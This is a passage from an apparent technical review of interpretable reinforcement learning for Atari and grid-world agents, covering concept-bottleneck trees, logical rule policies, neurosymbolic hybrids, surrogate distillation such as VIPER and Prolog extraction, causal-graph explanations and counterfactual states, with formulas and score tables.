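The guided agents scored higher than the pixel-based ones on seven games, though the differences in Pong and Bowling are within the spread between runs. The paper also counts Boxing as a win for SCoBots, but only the unguided SCoBots outscored the pixel-based agents there.

The comparison favours SCoBots because they received nearly exact object positions, which the pixel-based agents had to infer from the screen. Scores also depend on the game version. All the agents in the table played a newer version that repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. On the older version, the team's pixel-based agents scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix. The results show that agents restricted to named quantities can play these games well, but they do not rule out that the restriction lowers scores.

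The team imitated an imperfect detector by making the extractor miss objects 5 percent of the time and adding random position errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The agents learned about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. But this test used the neural version of the action selector, and a tree with sharp thresholds might be more sensitive to such errors.

Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced OCAtari with a detector that learns to find objects without labels, and replaced the tree with a set of if-then rules. Their best rule-based agent scored 14.4 in Pong, close to the 15.0 that the same setup scored with true object positions. In Boxing, the best score was 51.8 with the detector, compared with 91.2 with true positions. In Skiing, the detector classified many of the trees on the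 slope as the player. A mistake like that would give a false value to every relation involving the player, but the rules would look as sensible as before.

Converting the network to rules could also greatly reduce performance. In Pong, with true positions and all the concepts available, the network scored 17.4 and the rules extracted from it scored only 4.8. With unneeded concepts removed, the network scored 19.0 and the rules 15.0.

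### Why trees need relations

When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relation functions and left only object properties, the trees did worse on six of the nine games, while the neural versions did clearly worse only on Seaquest.

A network can subtract one position from another, but a decision tree can only compare one number at a time with a threshold. Suppose a tree has to determine whether the ball is above the paddle from their two heights alone. Testing whether the ball is above 100 and the paddle below 100 settles some cases. If both are above 100, the tree needs another threshold, such as 150, and so on. If the difference between the heights is given as an input, one test is enough.

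The relations therefore make the trees better and shorter. The experiment also means that a good score does not show whether a network uses the distances it receives or computes its own. A researcher has to examine the network to find out.

### Removing a concept

People can prune a SCoBot in four ways. They can remove an object or one of its properties, remove a relation function, prevent a function from comparing a particular pair of objects, or remove redundant actions.

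To repair the Pong agent, the team removed the enemy from its list of objects. The resulting agents scored 17.5 on the normal game and could also play when the enemy was invisible. They won points by returning the ball at steep angles that made it hard for the enemy to reach. Because the policy never receives the enemy's position, that position can't directly affect its actions, which is a guarantee a relevance map can't give. But a person first had to recognise the enemy as the wrong cue, and removing it would not remove a shortcut that used the remaining quantities.

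The named relations also make it easier to write extra rewards. In Kangaroo, the team rewarded movement towards the player's child, the joey, and the guided agents then completed the level instead of staying on the bottom floor to punch monkeys. In Skiing, the team first based the reward on the agent's horizontal distance from the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. After the team added a reward for speed, the final score was about 83 percent of the way from random play to the human score, although the paper describes it as human-level. In both games, the improvement came from the new reward, which a pixel-based agent could also have received during training.

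In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) question whether named concepts are necessary to repair the shortcut in Pong. They kept an ordinary convolutional network but blanked out everything in the picture except the objects. For comparison, they gave another agent a list of object properties. No agent trained on the altered games.

| Input | Original Pong | LazyEnemy | Invisible enemy |
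|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a blank background | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| White boxes in place of the objects | 21 | 11 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −21 |

The agent given the list lost every point when the enemy stood still, while the agents given masked pictures won. Blüml and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks favour objects that are close together, and that the masked network therefore relies on the ball that bounces off its paddle. They also found that masking did not consistently protect agents from rule changes in other games.

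This result fits the SCoBots experiments, in which unguided agents also failed without a visible enemy. Giving a policy named objects does not prevent it from learning shortcuts. The tree's advantage was that people could see the shortcut and remove it. The masked network avoided the shortcut, but its creators can only infer why.

### Policies written as logical rules

A tree for Pong refers to particular objects. Logical rules can instead use variables, which stand for any object of the right kind. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, introduced a system called NUDGE that learns such rules. In GetOut, a game in which the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door, one rule is

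right(agent) ← type(A, agent), type(K, key), not has_key(A), on_right(K, A)

The action is on the left of the arrow and its conditions are on the right. The rule means that the agent should go right if it has no key and there is a key to its right. Each condition gets a value between 0 and 1, so it can be partly true. For "close by", for example, a function computes the value from the distance between two objects. The policy outputs a probability for each action.

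NUDGE needs a neural network that already plays well. Starting from very general rules, it adds one condition at a time and keeps the rules that favour the same actions as the network. The score for each rule includes a correction that stops general rules from winning merely because they apply in many states. NUDGE then gives the surviving rules random weights and adjusts these as the agent plays:

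δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

W ← W + δ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here v is a neural network's estimate of the state value, W are the rule weights, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction of weight change that makes the chosen action more likely. Suppose the agent goes right, receives no reward, and the estimated value rises from 4.0 to 4.5. With γ = 0.99, δ is 0.99 × 4.5 − 4.0 = 0.455. Because δ is positive, the update strengthens the rules that supported going right. If the estimated value had fallen, the update would have weakened them.

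A person who read only the rules and ignored these weights would miss much of what makes the policy work. In Loot, a game about matching keys to chests, NUDGE scored 5.66. With the same rules but every weight set to 1, it scored 0.51, about the same as random play.

The rules also transferred to some altered games without retraining. In a larger version of GetOut with five enemies, NUDGE scored 3.6 and a neural agent scored −20.9. In 3Fishes, the agent has to eat a smaller fish and avoid a bigger one. For a variant in which colour determines which fish are safe, the researchers adapted the rules themselves by replacing the condition "is bigger" with "same colour", which shows how easy the rules are to edit. NUDGE then scored 3.3, compared with −0.4 for the neural agent.

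Delfosse and colleagues also computed gradient attributions for both kinds of agent in one GetOut state. For NUDGE, the important conditions were that the agent had no key and that the key was to its right. For the neural agent, the key's horizontal position and velocity scored highest, followed by the enemy's vertical velocity. They conclude that NUDGE gives better explanations because a key's velocity is irrelevant. But they are judging plausibility. The neural agent may have responded to the velocity, in which case the strange explanation was faithful.

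DERRL, a system from Hazra and De Raedt (2023), in *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning*, does not need a trained network to copy. For each action, its own network outputs the probability that each possible condition belongs in the rule. In Blocks World, where the agent has to put one particular block on another, it learned two rules:

move(X, Y) ← top(X), on(X, Z), isFloor(Y)

move(X, Y) ← top(X), top(Y), goal_on(X, Y)

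The upper rule takes a block from the top of a stack and puts it on the floor. Different variables must stand for different things, so Z has to be another block. The lower rule puts the block on its target once both are clear. Since neither rule names a particular block, both rules still apply when the goal changes or there are ten blocks.

DERRL calculates an action's probability from the strength of its rule. To get the strength, it adds up the weights of the conditions that hold, subtracts the total number of conditions in the rule and adds 1, with a minimum of zero. Suppose a rule has two conditions with weights 0.8 and 0.7. If both hold, its strength is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5. If only the first holds, the sum is 0.8 − 2 + 1 = −0.2, so the strength is 0. A rule with strength 0.5 gives its action a probability of 0.62 when the only other action has a strength of 0.

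Users can also supply background knowledge, which helps keep the rules short. For example, if a rule already requires that X is less than Y and Y is less than Z, adding the condition that X is less than Z is redundant, and training can penalise rules that include it. But in Blocks World the agent receives exact facts about every block, which makes the task much easier to express in logic than a game of reflexes.

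### Mixing rules with a neural network

Rules are poorly suited to fine movements, such as lining up with a monkey to punch it. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, combined a logical policy with a convolutional network:

π = β × π_neural + (1 − β) × π_logic

The network's weight, β, lies between 0 and 1 and changes from state to state. If the network gives "punch" a probability of 0.7, the logical policy gives it 0.1, and β is 0.8, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. A second set of readable rules determines β. In Kangaroo, these rules give more weight to the network when a monkey or a coconut is near, and to the logical policy when nothing is around.

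A language model, GPT-4o, wrote the rules and the functions that evaluate their conditions, and training adjusted the weights. The team deliberately left some skills out of the prompt, such as punching monkeys, so the neural part had to learn them. In the scores below, 0 is random play and 100 is human play.

| Game | BlendRL | SCoBots | NUDGE | Pixel-based PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 474 | 150 | 112 | 26 |
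| Seaquest | 95 | 52 | −4 | 15 |
| Donkey Kong | 48 | 6 | 2 | 28 |

The obvious worry is that the network does most of the work while the rules supply a pleasant explanation. Shindo and colleagues acknowledge that the neural part is less interpretable and raise the possibility that a hybrid agent might rely on only one module. To discourage this, they add a term to training:

−β log β − (1 − β) log(1 − β)

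It is largest when β is ½ and zero when either part has full control. In 1,000 recorded steps of play in Kangaroo and Seaquest, control switched between the two parts. During training in Seaquest, the network gained more control as the agent reached stages with more enemies.

These records show when each part has control, but not how much it contributes. A term that rewards mixing could keep the rules active even where they are useless. Games without enemies or, in Donkey Kong, without barrels provide better evidence. The pixel-based PPO agents scored 0 in all three, while BlendRL averaged 187, 113 and 263 points, with wide variation between runs. The blending rules give control to the logical policy when no danger is near, so that policy probably did much of the navigation. Switching off each part in turn during the normal game would be a more direct test.

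### Learning what "left of" means

The phrase "left of" needs a different definition in each game. In Kangaroo, the player should count as left of a ladder only if both are on the same floor. In Seaquest, a diver can be to the left at any depth. In Skiing, the definition depends on the player's position relative to the flags ahead. BlendRL uses a fixed function for each of these relations, while *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) replaces the functions with small neural networks that learn the definitions during play.

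Each of these networks takes the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects, divided by the width and height of the screen, and outputs how true the relation is, from 0 to 1. If both objects move by the same amount, the offsets stay the same, and so does the output.

Reward alone could produce a function that helps the agent but does not match its name. A language model therefore writes a general definition of each relation as a short program. GRAIL compares this with the learned function on a grid of 49 by 49 offsets and adds the disagreement to the training loss:

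L = L_BlendRL + (1 − d × t/T) × c × L_alignment

The setting c controls how strongly the language model's definition guides training, t is the current step, and T is the total number of steps. The guidance fades to nothing by the end if d is 1 and stays constant if d is 0.

The researchers first trained only the logical policy, in games without enemies and with rewards only for reaching major goals. The rules and their weights stayed fixed, so the agent had to learn the definitions. The table gives the average returns.

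| Source of the definitions | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned without guidance | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 | 981 |

In Kangaroo, neither the language models' definitions nor reward was enough alone, but together they nearly matched the experts. In Seaquest, definitions learned without guidance did almost as well as the best ones. In Skiing, where scores closer to zero are better, GRAIL improved the score with Claude's definitions from −5,388 to −5,021, but slightly worsened the score with GPT-4o's, from −5,171 to −5,253.

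The team then froze the definitions and trained the neural part and the blending module in the full games, with enemies. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude had the highest return, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per game, while BlendRL with expert definitions reached it 3.48 times. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest return, 4,706, but never achieved the goal of rescuing all six divers. GRAIL with GPT-4o achieved it 1.05 times per game.

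The Seaquest result strengthens the worry about hybrids, because someone who read only BlendRL's rules would have a poor idea of how this agent played. The rules describe collecting divers and surfacing, but the agent earned its points without completing a rescue. It probably earned most of them by shooting enemies, which the neural part handles.

### When a concept does not match its name

A learned relation can also stop matching its name. In Skiing, GRAIL's "left of flag" came to mean something like "to the left of the flag and slightly uphill of it". The uphill condition is useful because the skier has to start turning before reaching the flag, but a reader would not guess it from the name.

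Other learned concepts were wrong in some Kangaroo agents. "Left of ladder" also held for ladders on other floors, so an agent could move right because it was to the left of a ladder on a different floor. "On ladder" favoured the top floor even for ladders lower down. Shindo and colleagues think the large reward for reaching the top caused this second error.

They reply that such errors usually appear when the language model's guidance is too weak, and they call fully accurate concepts an open challenge. But stronger guidance has a drawback. In the Kangaroo experiments, performance improved as the learned definitions moved away from the language model's, so the method works partly by changing what the words mean.

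But these mismatches are easy to find. Each relation depends on only two numbers, so a researcher can plot its value for every offset and compare the plot with the relation's name. This is much harder for the hidden units of a convolutional network. Before relying on a rule, a user should check these plots as well as the rule's wording.

### Who chooses the words?

People must choose the relation functions for SCoBots and the conditions from which NUDGE can build rules. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that NUDGE can approximate a neural policy only if the set of conditions is rich enough. If "speed" is missing, the rules cannot include it, even when a good player would use it.

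The explanation therefore partly reflects the designers' beliefs about the game, though this does not make it unfaithful, since the policy uses only the available vocabulary. Some methods address this by making the vocabulary easier to supply or extend. SCoBots users can add functions, and BlendRL uses a language model to write the conditions. GRAIL goes further and learns what the relations mean, but it must still be given the list of relations, the rules and the object positions.

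In a maze game such as Ms. Pac-Man, the straight-line distance between the player and a ghost ignores the walls between them. Delfosse and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding a path-finding method. Blüml and colleagues found that convolutional agents could play Ms. Pac-Man without seeing the maze. The agents scored 5,880 when only the objects were visible and 3,174 with the full picture.

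An agent that can't see part of a game may still play well by memorising the layout. In River Raid, agents that saw the objects but not the river scored about 7,900, but 2,900 when the river's shape changed. Agents that saw the full picture scored 6,700 on the changed river. An explanation that mentioned only objects and their distances would leave out the river, even though the agent's actions depended on where the river was.

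### Readable in principle

A policy can consist entirely of named quantities and still be hard to understand. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) includes a SCoBots tree for Pong with about 30 tests. Some of these are easy to interpret, such as the height of the paddle minus the height of the ball. Others subtract the enemy's vertical position from the ball's horizontal position, which has no obvious meaning in the game. Several tests lead to the same action whatever the result.

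The printed tree also compares the paddle with the ball in several places. It may come from a different training run than the one that exposed the Pong shortcut, but it illustrates the risk of judging a policy from a single path. A path accurately explains one decision, but showing that the agent largely ignores the ball requires checking the whole tree.

Emunds and colleagues count 16 rules with 46 conditions in a NUDGE policy for Seaquest. They calculate that a reader would have to check 23.6 conditions on average to explain a decision. This assumes the reader goes through the rules in order and stops at the first that applies. Since NUDGE combines weighted rules, a full explanation could require more.

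Emunds and colleagues' alternative, NEXUS, uses readable rules only to choose between skills. In Seaquest, the agent surfaces if its oxygen is low or it has collected all the divers. Otherwise it fights if an enemy is close and looks for divers if none is. The policy has four branches and needs about three checks per decision. But a neural network carries out each skill, so the rules can explain why the agent fights but not why it moves left during the fight. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave a study with human readers for future work.

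### One agent's rules and another agent's reasons

A readable agent can suggest what to test in a pixel-based agent that plays the same game, but the tests must be run on the pixel-based agent itself. In Pong, the tree suggested which cue to test, and changing the game provided the evidence about the pixel-based agents. The masking experiments show why such tests are necessary. Several agents scored a perfect 21 in Pong, but when the enemy stood still, some lost every point and others were hardly affected.

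Delfosse and colleagues argue for using policies that people can inspect from the start, because explanations made afterwards may not be faithful. This works well for a designer who can obtain reliable object positions and is free to choose the agent. It does not help someone who needs to know how an already trained pixel-based network makes its decisions.

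## Can a readable surrogate be extracted from a trained network?

Researchers can try to copy a trained network's behaviour into a model that people can read, a process called distillation. They run the network, record the state and action at each step, and fit a decision tree, a set of rules or an equation to the records. Of the 34 surrogate methods in Saulières' review, 17 use decision trees. A surrogate can reproduce nearly all of a network's actions while relying on different cues.

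### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of success is the share of states in which the surrogate and the network choose the same action:

agreement = states with the same action / all states tested

Many papers call this number fidelity. The name is misleading, because a surrogate can score highly without being faithful.

The agreement rate also depends on where the states come from. Suppose a tree chooses the same action as a Pong network in 95 percent of the states from the network's own games. When the tree plays, a mistake may leave the paddle in a position that the network never gets into. The tree has no training examples for that position, so it is likely to make more mistakes.

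*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) found this problem in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Surrogates trained only on states the network had reached crashed, with returns between −467 and −240, even as finer rules raised their agreement with the network. When the training data also included states the surrogates had reached, the best return was 155, compared with 221 for the network.

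### How VIPER extracts a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, the algorithm that later produced the SCoBots trees. It builds on DAgger, an earlier method that also collects states from the copy's own play. VIPER repeats four steps:

1. Play several games, using the network in the first round and the latest tree after that.
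2. Record every state, together with the action the network would choose there.
3. Draw a training set from all the records so far, favouring states where a mistake would be costly.
4. Fit a new decision tree to this set.

At the end, it keeps the best of the trees. The probability of drawing a state in step 3 is proportional to

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

which is the difference between following the network and taking the worst available action. Suppose a Pong network rates "up" at 0.80 and "down" at 0.76 while the ball is travelling away. The weight is 0.04. If the ratings are 0.80 and −0.90 when the ball is about to arrive, the weight is 1.70, so VIPER draws that state more than 40 times as often. For networks that output only action probabilities, it uses the logarithms of the probabilities as Q-values.

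Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show that, without the weights, counting how often a copy makes the best choice can favour a copy that earns nothing. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The best policy goes left, turns down just before the end and collects a reward of, say, 30. A copy that always goes left makes the best choice at nine of its ten steps, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. A copy that always goes right makes the best choice only at its last step, yet earns more than 29 at the other end.

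In Atari Pong, the original policy was a deep Q-network that played from images, while VIPER's tree received the ball's position and velocity and four numbers describing the agent's paddle. With 769 nodes, the tree won by 21 points, the maximum, as the network did. A smaller VIPER tree with 127 nodes scored 20. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to score 21.

Some policies don't fit into a small tree. For a simulated running robot, the extracted tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that extracted trees perform poorly when a tree can't approximate the original policy well.

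Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because it is easier to prove facts about them. In a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, a 31-node tree played perfectly in trials. A program that checks all possible cases then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wavered and could miss the ball. The team added a node and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

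This proof is enough for someone who plans to use the tree as the controller, but it does not apply to the original network. The network did not fail from that starting position, so the tree had a fault that the network lacked.

### Rules in Prolog

Garrido-Merchán turns a network into an ordered list of rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, using a vocabulary that a person supplies. The method adds one rule at a time, giving priority to rules that cover many of the remaining states and match the network's action in most of them.

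In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid. The vocabulary includes "facing the key", "carrying the key" and nav, a function that finds the shortest path to an object and returns the next move along it. One extracted program begins:

act(S, A) ← nav(S, goal, A)

act(S, pick up) ← facing_key(S)

act(S, toggle) ← facing_door(S), carrying_key(S)

S is the state and A is an action. The agent follows the first rule that applies. If there is an open path to the goal, the agent takes the next step along it. Otherwise, if it is facing the key, it picks the key up, and so on. The rules are relational because nav depends on the agent's position relative to the object, the walls and the door.

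Garrido-Merchán trained 15 networks and extracted surrogates on 8 by 8 grids, then tested them on grids of other sizes without retraining. Some decision trees received the same relational vocabulary, while others received the coordinates of the agent and the objects. The table gives the average returns.

| Policy | 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 | 16 by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
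| Prolog rules | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| VIPER tree with relations | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| Trees with coordinates | 0 | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0 |

The trees with coordinates failed because a test such as "the agent's column is at least 5" describes a different situation on a grid of another size. They were also far larger, with medians of 359 and 387 leaves, while the Prolog programs had a median of nine rules. On grids of the training size, the Prolog rules agreed with the network in 91 percent of held-out states and the relational trees in about 99 percent, but the two transferred equally well.

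The network also did well on the new grids, so its scores there are similar to those of the rules. Garrido-Merchán does not compare the individual actions of the network and the rules on those grids. The supplied vocabulary also includes the search for the shortest path, so the rules may predict the network's moves without showing that the network calculates a path.

In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the vocabulary contained only thresholds on four measurements, with no relations. A nine-rule program chose the same action as the network in about 90 percent of states but scored about 210, compared with 490 for the network, because small errors built up over a long game.

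Garrido-Merchán gives an exact formula for the return that a copy loses:

J(network) − J(copy) = [1 / (1 − γ)] × Σ d(s) A(s, a)

J is the expected return, and the sum runs over the states where the network and the copy choose different actions. d(s) is the share of time the network spends in state s, with later visits counting for less. A(s, a) is the advantage of the network's action a over the copy's action, assuming the copy chooses every action after that. The loss therefore depends on which states the copy gets wrong as well as how many.

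A bound based only on how often the rules and the network disagree must cover the worst case. In another key-and-door game, 5 percent disagreement gave a bound of about 990 on the difference in return, although the best possible return was 0.81. The actual difference was 0.073, and the rules earned the higher return.

The method can also edit the rules to increase their return. For networks whose training was stopped early, the edited rules reached the best possible return in 14 of 15 runs, but they matched the network's actions only about 71 percent of the time. Garrido-Merchán describes the result as a repaired program rather than a faithful clone. A user who wants to understand the network should therefore read the unedited rules.

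### Trees over unnamed features

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) use features produced by a neural network instead of features defined by a person. A convolutional network compresses each Atari observation into 16 unnamed numbers. They recorded 1,000 games per agent and fitted three kinds of surrogate: decision trees; logistic regression, which turns weighted sums of features into action probabilities; and linear regression, which computes one number and rounds it to the nearest action number. They also computed Shapley values but did not use them in the fitting.

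In one Ms. Pac-Man state, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The network had taken the same action in 99.7 percent of the recorded states that followed this path. A language model translated the path into a sentence explaining that the agent acted "because feature F13 exceeded its root threshold".

Nobody knows what feature 13 represents. It might encode the distance from the player to a ghost, or a mixture of several things. Each test uses a single feature, so any relation between objects would have to be encoded in the features already. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features lack meaning. The surrogate makes only the last step of the decision readable, because a neural network still computes the features from pixels.

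The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's.

| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87 | 42 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74 | 64 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 99 | 91 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 103 | 107 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 46 | 198 | −1,471 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 82 | 99 | −258 |

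Linear regression treats action numbers as quantities, with action 7 halfway between actions 6 and 8, but the numbers are only labels. In LunarLander, where the features are physical measurements such as speed and angle, the tree agreed with the DQN agent in 78 percent of states and logistic regression in 73 percent. Yet logistic regression earned a return more than four times the tree's and about twice the DQN agent's. Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure of success. That is a doubtful way to judge an explanation, because a copy that lands much better than the original must differ from it in ways that matter.

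Perfect agreement can also be uninformative. One A2C agent took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded Ms. Pac-Man states. A decision tree with a single leaf copies this agent exactly but doesn't explain why it always chooses that action.

In one study, 50 people worked out which action a tree would choose. This tests whether people can follow the tree, not whether the tree explains the network. The participants also probably saw a different tree from the one in the paper's worked examples for this game, because the questions contain feature values in the thousands, while the values in the examples are below 13.

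### Graphs of causes

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects, using variables that experts choose. For MicroRTS, a small strategy game, these are counts such as the number of barracks or heavy units on each side.

For every pair of variables, the system fits a model that predicts the change in one from the value of the other and of all the remaining variables. The model, BART, adds up many small regression trees and estimates its own uncertainty. The effect of the suspected cause is

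effect = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

Here f is the predicted change and x holds the values of the remaining variables. For a numerical variable, 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The system draws an arrow if at least 97.5 percent of the sampled effects have the same sign.

An arrow can show that one count affects another, but not how the two combine. The graph could include a relation, such as the distance between two units, only if an expert had added it as a variable.

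To test the graphs, Zhang and colleagues used them to predict the actions of trained agents. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Game | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| LunarLander | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| PongDuel | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

CausalXRL was the most accurate in three of the four games. But it combines the predictions of many trees and was compared with a single tree, so the gain may come from a more flexible model rather than the causal graph. The test also left out states in which the graph showed no cause for the action. Zhang and colleagues say their graphs are surrogates for behaviour and are not meant to recover "the agent's internal reasoning".

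### What an action leads to, and what led to it

In a MicroRTS graph, an arrow runs from the agent's barracks to its light units. It partly reflects a rule of the game, since only barracks can produce light units, and partly the agent's decision to produce them. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, separate these influences with two equations:

action = f_A(state, hidden factors)

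next state = f_S(state, action, hidden factors)

A causal model of the policy describes what led to the action (f_A), while a causal model of the environment describes what the action leads to (f_S).

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) proposes an action influence model, which represents the environment with a separate equation for each action that affects a variable. To explain why an agent chose one action over another, the system calculates what each would lead to and describes the difference. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for instance, the explanation might be that building barracks leads to more soldiers and gathering minerals does not.

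The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a study of explanations based on a causal graph. People who received them predicted a StarCraft II agent's behaviour better and were more satisfied, but did not trust the agent significantly more. The graph had to be drawn by hand. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) introduced a method that learns the graph from data but still needs a list of the variables.

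Such a model can be correct without explaining the policy. In Pong, it could show that moving up brings the paddle level with the ball, which would be true whether the agent follows the ball or the enemy paddle. The model explains why the move was useful, but the reader has to assume that the agent chose it for that reason. A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds a decision tree to represent the policy. That tree is a surrogate, so it also leaves open which cues the original agent used.

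### Two cues that move together

Suppose a network playing Pong moves its paddle up whenever the enemy paddle is above its own. One surrogate for this network compares the agent's paddle with the enemy paddle, and another compares the agent's paddle with the ball. In normal games, the enemy paddle stays almost level with the ball, so the two surrogates usually predict the same move.

| Ball, enemy | Network | Ball surrogate | Enemy surrogate |
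|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 49 (normal) | up | up | up |
| 30, 31 (normal) | down | down | down |
| 50, 30 (altered) | down | up | down |
| 30, 50 (altered) | up | down | up |

In normal play, the surrogates differ only in the rare frames where the agent's paddle is vertically between the ball and the enemy. These few disagreements look like ordinary copying errors, so an analyst could easily choose the ball surrogate because it makes more sense to a human player.

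VIPER's perfect Pong tree may have matched the original network's score while relying on a different cue. The tree had no information about the enemy, but most of the deep Q-learning agents in later experiments lost heavily when the enemy stood still, which suggests that they relied on it. Bastani and colleagues did not run that test on their network, so it is unknown whether it had the same weakness.

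The same problem occurs in imitation learning, where a program learns from human demonstrations. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot can succeed in every training example by locating the bowl. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), a driving program sees a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and learns to brake only when the light is on.

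*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that the driving failure is better understood as covariate shift, in which the program's own actions take it into states that are rare in its training data. This matters for distillation because VIPER can correct such a shift. A surrogate that brakes only when the brake light is on will drive on when it is off, and VIPER would then record that the network brakes in those states. These new examples separate the two cues. But collecting more of the robot's own states does not help if the cup and the bowl stay together whatever the robot does. It does not help much in Pong either, because the enemy follows the ball whichever surrogate is playing.

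CausalXRL has a similar limit. Its causal estimates assume that the list of variables includes everything that affects both the suspected cause and its effect. Even with a complete list, the model needs examples in which one cue changes and the other does not. If the ball and the enemy never move apart, it has no data to support its prediction for a high ball and a low enemy.

### Agreement on altered states

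An experimenter can separate the cues by moving the ball and the enemy independently, then compare the network's action with each surrogate's. The ball surrogate is wrong in both altered states in the table. Two such states give better evidence of which cue the network uses than thousands of normal frames in which the cues agree.

The experimenter also has to change things that the surrogate leaves out, because testing only the surrogate's own variables would never reveal a cue it is missing. VIPER's Pong tree has no input for the enemy, so moving only the enemy cannot change the tree's action. If the network's action did change, the tree would be missing a cue that the network uses.

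Among the three 2026 systems, Garrido-Merchán's comes closest to such a test with its larger and smaller grids, because resizing the grid separates an object's coordinates from its position relative to the agent. Comparing the rules' actions with the network's on those grids would show whether they still match, which the returns alone cannot show.

Altered states can fall outside the training distribution, so positions that can occur in the game are safer to test on. A later section describes how to design and check these tests.

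High agreement across many altered states would be good evidence that the surrogate responds to the tested cues as the network does, but it would not show that the two calculate their actions in the same way. For example, a network that subtracts the paddle's height from the ball's could choose the same action in every tested state as a tree that compares each height with a long series of thresholds.

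## Do altered states explain decisions, and do people learn from them?

An experimenter who moves objects to separate two cues has to think of the cues first. Methods that generate counterfactual states are meant to remove that requirement. Given a state and an action the agent did not choose, they search for a similar state in which the agent would choose that action. With the older methods, the agent often does not choose that action when given the new state. These explanations have helped people identify an agent's goals and predict its moves, but have not helped them choose between agents. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied such methods to agents only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

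### What one altered state can show

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Ms. Pac-Man in which the agent, with a ghost nearby, does not take the shortest path to a pill in the top right corner. A relevance map that highlights both the ghost and the pill does not show whether the agent is avoiding the ghost or has failed to recognise the path. In the altered state, the ghost is gone and the agent heads straight for the pill, which suggests that the ghost caused the detour.

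An altered state can also suggest that the agent uses a relation between objects. Suppose the agent turns away from a ghost three squares to its right, but goes right when the ghost is eight squares away. A map could mark the ghost in both states, but comparing them shows that the ghost's position changes the action. As with the player and the flag, we would need a third state, with the agent and the ghost moved together, to tell whether the agent uses the distance between them.

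The comparison is much less informative if several things change at once. Suppose the altered state removes a ghost on the right and adds a pellet there, and the agent now goes right. At least three policies fit this result:

| State | Avoids ghosts | Follows pellets | Needs both a pellet and no ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost, no pellet (original) | does not go right | does not go right | does not go right |
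| No ghost, pellet (altered) | goes right | goes right | goes right |
| Ghost, pellet | does not go right | goes right | does not go right |
| No ghost, no pellet | goes right | does not go right | does not go right |

The lower two rows, which undo one change at a time, distinguish the policies. With five changes, there are 30 states that keep some but not all of them, so an altered state is most useful when it differs from the original in only one or two ways.

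*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) applies this principle to driving models that state their reasons in words. It removes from the camera image the one object that the model named as relevant, runs the model again, and compares the new reasoning and path with the originals. It reports the change in path relative to the change caused by blanking the cameras, because some models respond more strongly than others to any change in the image.

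### Redrawing the frame

The first method for agents that work from images came from Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers divide the agent's network in two. The earlier layers turn the frames into 256 internal numbers, and the last layer turns those into action probabilities.
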